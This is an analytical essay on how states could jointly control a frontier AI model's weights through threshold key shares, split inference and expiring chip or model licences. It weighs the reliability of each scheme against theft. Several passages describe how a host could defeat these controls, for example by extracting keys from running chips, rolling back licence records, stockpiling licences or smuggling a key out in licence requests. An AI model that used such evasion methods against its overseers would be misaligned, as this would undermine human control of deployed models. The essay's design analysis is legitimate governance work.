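Suppose three of five states approve releasing the key to a data centre in one of the five, and a month later the other four object to how the host is using the model. They can refuse its next request, but the host only needs to make one when a machine restarts, so refusing would gradually reduce the number of machines running the model. If the host has extracted the data key from even one machine, it never has to ask again. The other states keep a say in how the model is used only if the permission expires and the chips enforce the expiry even against the host that operates them.

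Some states may want a release to be permanent. Aarne and Petrie consider a leading state sharing its model with other states' protected chips so that it can't take the model back and the recipients can use it in private. A state that fears being cut off would want this, but not one that fears what its neighbour will do with the model. The states have to settle this disagreement in the treaty before anyone can choose the cryptography.

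### How many holders should have to agree

A high threshold makes theft harder but also makes it likelier that a legitimate release will fail. If each of n holders is reachable with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k are reachable is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. With five holders, each reachable 90% of the time, exactly three are reachable 7.3% of the time, exactly four 32.8%, and all five 59.0%. A three-of-five rule therefore works 99.1% of the time. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker gets enough shares, if p is the chance of compromising each holder. The table uses 5% for that.

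| Holders needed | Release possible | Attacker gets enough shares | Refusals that block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% | 1 |

For machines that restart every day, requiring three of five holders seems sensible. Requiring a fourth would make theft about 39 times less likely, but about one release in 12 would fail. For a rare decision, such as approving a new data centre, the states can wait a day for a missing holder, so requiring four of five would be better.

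These figures are too optimistic for real states, because allies are not independent. They share intelligence, buy equipment from the same companies and come under pressure from the same powerful partner. Suppose three of the five holders are allies, and there is a 2% chance that they secretly pool their shares or that one flaw exposes all three. The chance of compromise under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%, which is 18 times as high. Adding more allies as holders would do little to reduce that chance.

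A better arrangement is to require both sides of a rivalry to take part in any release. The states could split the key into two parts, both required, and give one to each of two blocs. Each bloc would then divide its part among three holders, any two of whom could use it. If each holder again has a 90% chance of taking part and a 5% chance of having its share obtained by an attacker, a release would be possible 94.5% of the time, and an attacker would get enough shares 0.005% of the time. Even if all three holders in one bloc colluded, they could not use the key without the other bloc's part.

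This gives each bloc a veto, which major states would probably demand anyway. Aarne and Petrie expect them to resist simple voting on chip rules, since the others could combine against them, for instance to slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses. To block a decision alone, a state needs n − k + 1 of the n votes. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. Under a three-of-five rule, a state with two votes would leave the others with the three they need.)

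### The election that nobody could count

A system that needs every key holder to take part can fail, even when experts run it. IACR, the international association of cryptographers, had to void its online election in November 2025 (IACR, 2025). The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and decrypting the result required all three trustees, who each held part of the key.

All three key holders had to contribute, so that no two could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. Two did, but the third had irretrievably lost their private key, so nobody could read the result. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

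The association replaced the trustee and scheduled a new election for 21 November to 20 December. It also promised the trustees a written procedure and adopted a rule that two of them would be enough, instead of all three. If each trustee had an independent 2% chance of losing a key, the new rule would reduce the chance of failure from 5.9% to 0.12%, but it would also let two dishonest trustees read the votes.

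The cryptographers could repeat their election in a month, but states that lost too many shares of a model's key might have to pay to train the model again. They would therefore be tempted to keep a backup of the whole key, and whoever held it could use the key without the other states' consent. It would be safer for each state to keep a second copy of its own share in another building. A state that lost one copy would still have the other, and a thief who stole one would have only one share.

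### Proposals for multinational custody

Detailed proposals for dividing a model's key among states are hard to find. Al Ramiah and colleagues devote one sentence to multiparty decryption, which they suggest as a more advanced form of model locking. They don't specify who the parties would be, how many would have to agree, or what would happen if one left. Since model locking doesn't restrict the developer's internal use, the other parties could veto only the model's release elsewhere.

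*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a stronger idea, shared model governance, in which all the parties must agree before anyone can train or run a model. Each party could hold a different part of the weights, or they could use secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. The paper also considers homomorphic encryption, with private keys controlling who can read the model's results. These methods could give the parties control over every use, but homomorphic encryption is still far too slow for a frontier model.

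Scher and Thiergart propose a cheaper version called bottlenecked, distributed inference. Most of the model would run in a state's own data centres, but a small, essential part, such as one layer, would run only at an internationally monitored site. The model would be unusable without that site, so inspectors could concentrate on one building even if the other data centres were secret. They rate the feasibility as medium and estimate that development would take one to five years.

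This arrangement solves the problem of control after release, because the host needs the site for every token. But it could slow replies and require a lot of bandwidth. Suppose the model passes 16,000 two-byte numbers from each layer to the next. The host would have to send 32 KB to the site for every token and receive 32 KB back. If the round trip took a tenth of a second, the model could generate each reply at no more than ten tokens a second, although the site could serve many replies at once. At a million tokens a second in total, the connection would have to carry 32 GB a second in each direction.

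The host would also see every input to the missing layer and every output from it. At a million tokens a second, it could collect 86 billion matched examples a day and use them to train a replacement. Scher and Thiergart recognise this danger and require the missing part to be very hard to reconstruct or replace. Published tests of this on frontier models are hard to find, but one layer seems too little to stop a determined state for long. Keeping more layers at the site would make replacement harder but would also give the inspectors more computing to protect.

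The published plans for joint AI projects rely on controls other than divided keys, though such projects would seem a natural place for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership that would train a model in a cluster built to resist state espionage. If security was good enough, the project could then transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member state, partly because running the model in several places could be faster. Each recipient would have a full copy, so members could not veto one another's use of it.

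*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that might include rival states. Members worried about safety could withhold their investment, which could stop the next model but would not affect a finished one. The paper also warns that an illegitimate government could take control of such a project, and doubts that existing proposals satisfactorily explain how members would govern it.

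The table compares four of these designs. Where a proposal leaves a question open, the entry gives what the design implies.

| Question | Multiparty decryption (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Split inference (Scher and Thiergart) | Jointly signed chip rules (Aarne and Petrie) | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a veto? | Enough key holders to block a release | Whoever controls the site, over every token | Each major state or bloc, over new rules | Nobody, once each member has a copy |
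| What if a state seizes the machines? | It can attack running chips for the data key | Seizing the site yields at least the missing layer | The chips still enforce the rules, unless it defeats their protection | It may get a full copy |
| What if a state withdraws? | It loses future releases but may keep a data key | The site stops serving it, and it may train a replacement layer | It can start making chips without the rules | It keeps its copy |
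| Is there emergency access? | Not specified | Only if there is a second site | A majority can extend the current rules | Yes, from each member's copy |
| Who builds the trusted hardware? | Chip manufacturers | Whoever equips the monitored site | A joint project, or each bloc separately | Whoever equips the project's cluster |

### Emergencies and vetoes

A veto can stop a dangerous release, but a state can also use it to extract concessions. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the chips' rules expire after perhaps three months, and every major state must sign the next version. A state that refused to sign could shut down everyone's chips. It would gain more if it had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips.

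The proposed remedy is to let a majority extend the existing rules but not write new ones. With three major powers, however, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

A model's key is harder to handle, because any emergency procedure that releases it also lowers the threshold for attackers. Suppose four of five states must normally cooperate to release the data key, but they encrypt a second copy that any two can open in an emergency. An attacker then needs only two shares at any time, and the chance of compromise rises from 0.003% to 2.3%. Lowering the threshold only for extending permission on machines that already have the key would be safer, since an extension doesn't reveal the key to anyone.

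### Seizure and withdrawal

A state that seizes a building containing one share of the key gets very little. Seizing a data centre that is running the model is more serious, because the state can then take its time attacking the chips. If it kept the power on, it could also use the model until the permission to run it expired.

Split inference makes the monitored site especially valuable. Scher and Thiergart want it to withstand insiders from the host country. They also note that the site would receive the model's internal numbers instead of readable text, which makes monitoring harder. They propose that the host submit all its inputs and outputs, and that the site re-run a small fraction of them through the full model. The site would need all the weights to do that, so a government that seized the site could get the entire model. The site should therefore be in a country that has little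 to gain from the model, and the weights used for checks should be locked separately.

If any three of five states can recover the key and one leaves the treaty, the remaining four can change their shares without changing the key. Each splits zero into random shares and distributes them, and each state adds the shares it receives to its old one. The departed state's share can no longer be combined with the new ones to recover the key. But any three old shares still can recover it, so the four must destroy theirs, and none of them can prove that it has. If three states leave together, they can recover the key with their old shares.

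Aarne and Petrie expect a state's withdrawal from jointly signed chip rules to be gradual, because the state would have to manufacture new chips without the restrictions. That would give the other states time to react. A state that leaves with a model's data key, however, can use the key the same day.

### Whose hardware the states would trust

Shares protect the key only until an accelerator receives it, so every state has to trust that accelerator, including states that had no part in making it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that frontier chips depend essentially on NVIDIA for design and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, for fabrication. Countries outside that supply chain would rely on two companies they don't control.

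Aarne and Petrie prefer a jointly designed security system, in which each side has to justify every choice, because a hidden weakness is hard to find afterwards. If rival blocs can't work together, each could build its own security processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which seems affordable for a model important enough to need a treaty.

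The blocs would also have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose having representatives of each bloc on site, sending chips to randomly chosen testing facilities, and taking apart about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sampling would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But they acknowledge that one compromised device may be enough to extract a model, and the sampling would have a 0.1% chance of catching it.

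## Expiring licences and the withdrawal of keys

The states that hold a model's key can keep any control after releasing it only if the machines running the model stop by themselves, because the host can block a command to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* makes this point about chips that are in unknown places, physically shielded and without an Internet connection. It proposes a deadman's switch, which stops the chip unless new permissions keep arriving. A decryption licence does the same for a model. It lets an approved accelerator run the weights for a set time or amount of work, after which the accelerator needs another signed permission.

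### Permission for a chip and permission for a model

Most published designs license chips, not models. In offline licensing, a chip needs a current licence to do any work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* compares the licences to temporary passwords. Each licence covers a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

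Chip licences and model licences differ most when weights leak. A chip whose licence has expired can't run any model, including one stolen in plaintext. A model licence restricts only the accelerators that obtain that model's key, so anyone with the plaintext weights can ignore it. But refusing a chip licence also stops every harmless program on that chip. Neither licence affects chips outside the scheme.

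*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to add licences to existing chips with a firmware update. A regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts, it checks that the signature is valid, that the file names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, counts down the allowance as it runs, and halts at zero until it gets another licence.

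Petrie estimated that a fairly robust version would take six months to develop, and thought NVIDIA's H100 probably had the necessary security features. He accepted that physical attacks could defeat the firmware, but expected them to be expensive and unreliable across thousands of chips. Those difficulties would hinder a large training run more than the use of a leaked model, which needs only one server.

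*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes Petrie's later design for new chips. As many as 10,000 small circuits are spread through each chip, and each one blocks an essential operation unless it has its own permission. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip, which should be very difficult. However, the design wouldn't keep a data key secret.

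### Intel's paid features

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a precedent for offline licensing. Intel sold some of its Xeon server processors with features switched off, and customers could pay to activate them. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022) describes the activation software. An administrator loads an authentication key into the processor, followed by a token for the feature. The processor checks the token against the key, and the feature becomes fully available after a cold reboot. The administrator can also read a certificate listing the processor's current licences.

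This is good evidence that an ordinary commercial processor can check a licence and change its own configuration, but weaker evidence that licences can expire. Intel offered a one-time activation as well as a pay-per-use plan, and Box's software has no separate command for withdrawing a licence. According to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023), switching features on and off was also expected to be harder on customers' own premises, where Intel might not have access to the servers.

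Customers disliked Intel's pay-as-you-go chip licensing because it charged them extra for circuits already in their processors. Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and has apparently abandoned the programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel's customers could do without the extra features, but a regulator would be withholding the whole chip.

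### What makes a licence run out

For a licence to expire, the machine needs a clock or counter that the host can't change. Under the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a running program that misses a renewal must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique's article for the Agentic AI Foundation leaves the deployment team to supply a suitable time source. A host that controlled this source could slow it to make a one-day licence last for months.

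Petrie's cycle counter mostly avoids this problem, because slowing the chip's clock also slows its work. But a cycle allowance has no end date, so an unused licence stays valid for years. A locked model's program could instead count the tokens it generates and request new permission from the key server after every million.

The machine also has to prevent the host from restoring an earlier state. If a chip recorded its used licences in ordinary flash memory, the host could copy that memory, use up a licence and then write the old copy back, and the chip would accept the same licence again. Petrie suggests recording licences in eFuses, tiny links that a chip can change but not reset. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one, 100 eFuses would last about eight years with 30-day licences but little more than three months with daily ones. Restarts would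 use them up faster, because a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence and needs a new one.

The host might also restore old firmware. A version from before the licensing scheme would still have a valid signature from the manufacturer, so the chip has to store the number of the oldest version it may run.

A chip can avoid keeping a record of licences by generating a new random number for each request and accepting only a licence signed for that number. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses this method in its main design, and the allowance always starts at zero when the power comes on. The random numbers for one chip total about 10 kilobytes, which the paper acknowledges may worry operators of isolated data centres. The worry is justified for a locked model, because a rigged chip could disguise the 32-byte data key as a random number and hide it in a single request,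 which has room for more than 300 copies.

When the licence ends, wiping the data key won't stop a loaded model, because the accelerator has already decrypted the weights. The software must also clear the weights from memory and refuse new requests. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program can't establish that a real system has erased its memory. Auditors would have to test erasure on the actual hardware and look for leftover copies, for instance in files that the system saves after a crash.

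Finally, there must be no plaintext elsewhere, since a licence expires only on machines that check it.

### Four kinds of withdrawal

When an owner says it has revoked access to a model, it could mean any of the actions in this table. None of them affects a thief who already has the old data key and the old encrypted file.

| Action | Approved machine already running the model | Thief with the old data key and old file |
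|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new key or licence | Runs until it restarts or its licence expires | No effect |
| Rotate the wrapping key | Keeps running | No effect |
| Re-encrypt the weights under a new data key | Keeps running, but needs the new key to load the new file | No effect |
| Stop the loaded model | Stops, if the machine obeys | No effect |

Rotation is the least effective way to withdraw a key. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that rotating a wrapping key in its key service doesn't re-encrypt any data, replace any data keys, or help if somebody has compromised a data key. According to AWS's guidance on rotation, the service also keeps every previous version of a wrapping key until the customer deletes the key entirely. Until then, anyone with permission to use the service can still unwrap a data key that was wrapped years ago.

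Re-encryption can help if a thief has stolen the encrypted weights or the data key, but not yet both. Suppose a thief copies the encrypted file on Monday and would be able to steal the key on Thursday. If the owner re-encrypts the weights with a new key on Wednesday and destroys every copy of the old one, the stolen file is useless. Friday would be too late, because the thief could already have decrypted the file. Similarly, a thief who took only the key gets nothing if the owner replaces every file encrypted with it, including the backups, before the thief can copy one.

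Help Net Security reports that WCM lets a builder withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. This works only if the customer's machines follow the rules.

### How long a licence should last

A shorter licence makes a refusal to renew take effect sooner but leaves less time to repair a failure of the licensing service. If the key holders decide at a random moment during a 30-day licence not to renew it, use continues for 15 days on average and 30 at most. A one-day licence cuts the average to half a day, but an outage longer than a day would then stop every lawful user. If renewals were spread evenly over time, a 12-hour outage would stop half of the machines on one-day licences and under 2% of those on 30-day licences.

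Machines can reduce the danger from an outage by renewing their licences early. If a licence lasts T days and machines renew every R days, each machine has between T − R and T days left at any time. Every machine can therefore keep running through an outage of T − R days, but a user who is refused renewal can also keep running for at least that long.

| Licence | Renewal | Average use after refusal | Longest use after refusal | Outage that every user survives |
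|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At expiry | 15 days | 30 days | None |
| 30 days | Every 15 days | 22.5 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 7 days | Every day | 6.5 days | 7 days | 6 days |
| 1 day | At expiry | 12 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 1 day | Every hour | 23.5 hours | 24 hours | 23 hours |

A seven-day licence with daily renewal seems a sensible compromise for a model that many people rely on. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also suggests a period of days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. The averages assume that refusal comes as a surprise, but a state that plans to break an agreement can renew just beforehand and get close to the maximum.

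Losing the key that signs the licences would be worse than an outage, because nobody could ever renew a licence again. If the public key is built into the chips, as in Petrie's hardware design, the authoriser can't simply switch to a new signing key. The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences. Using different signing keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from loss or theft.

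### Who would refuse

Petrie argues that chip manufacturers shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they might approve a bad customer to avoid the publicity of a refusal. Manufacturers could still distribute licences that a regulator had signed. The same conflict of interest applies to an AI company whose customers pay to use the locked model.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest approving renewals automatically in normal conditions. The authority would refuse if, for example, somebody moved a chip to a prohibited country or new export controls applied. A treaty would also benefit from clear grounds like these, with the key holders voting on disputed cases. An expiring licence makes refusal easier, since the holders only have to do nothing. But the model would also stop if the holders were deadlocked over an unrelated dispute.

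The threat to refuse licence renewals becomes less credible as more people depend on the model. Suppose a country runs a locked model on 1,250 servers, 50 of them for hospitals. If its government broke the agreement, the other states could refuse all 1,250 renewals, but patients who had no part in the breach would suffer. Knowing this, the government might expect the other states to back down.

A threat to renew only the licences for the hospitals' 50 servers would be more believable. Each licence covers a machine rather than a purpose, so the government could move its forbidden work onto those servers, but it would still lose 96% of its capacity. Partial refusal would be easier still with chips that slow down instead of stopping when their licences expire. Hospitals could also keep an older, unrestricted model for emergencies.

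These controls would be harder to apply to armed forces. A government is unlikely to depend in wartime on a model that a rival can switch off, for the same reason that Britain's submarines carry everything they need to launch their missiles. It would probably demand a very long licence or keep military use outside the agreement. Other states would then have less control over military use than over any other use, though it may be the one they fear most.

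### Preparing to leave

A state that expects to be refused new licences can stockpile them in advance. Under Petrie's firmware design, a state could leave 1,000 chips switched off for a year, collect 12 monthly licences for each, and then run the chips for a year after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attested evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing new ones. Licences tied to fresh random numbers are harder to stockpile, because a chip loses its allowance when it loses power. The authoriser would still have to limit how many licences it granted to a chip that stayed on.

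Extracting the plaintext would be more useful to the state than saving up licences. While its licence is valid, its machines hold the decrypted weights in memory, and an attack as quick as TEE.fail could easily be finished within even a one-day licence. The state could take the weights, test them on an undeclared server, and only then announce that it was leaving. Refusing it new licences would then have little effect, although the same refusal would hurt hosts that had kept their promise and had no plaintext.

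The threat of refusal can therefore encourage the preparations that make it ineffective. In an invented example, a state would lose 100 units from refusal and 5 from secretly preparing a plaintext copy. Preparing is worthwhile if the state thinks the chance of refusal is above 5%, so a more credible threat makes cheating more attractive. If inspectors had a 20% chance of catching the preparations, and getting caught meant losing another 100, the expected loss from preparing would rise to 25, and the state would prepare only if it thought the chance of refusal was above 25%.

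Better detection may therefore do more than a shorter licence to make refusal a deterrent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, but argues that physical access for inspectors can often substitute for technical mechanisms. Inspectors on site might see someone opening a server, and expelling them would give the other states some warning.

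A state can also prepare by training its own model. That may take years for a country with no leading AI developer and few chips, so the threat of refusal could keep it in the agreement. A country with its own chip industry and AI laboratories could replace the locked model much sooner, and repeated threats would give it a reason to start.
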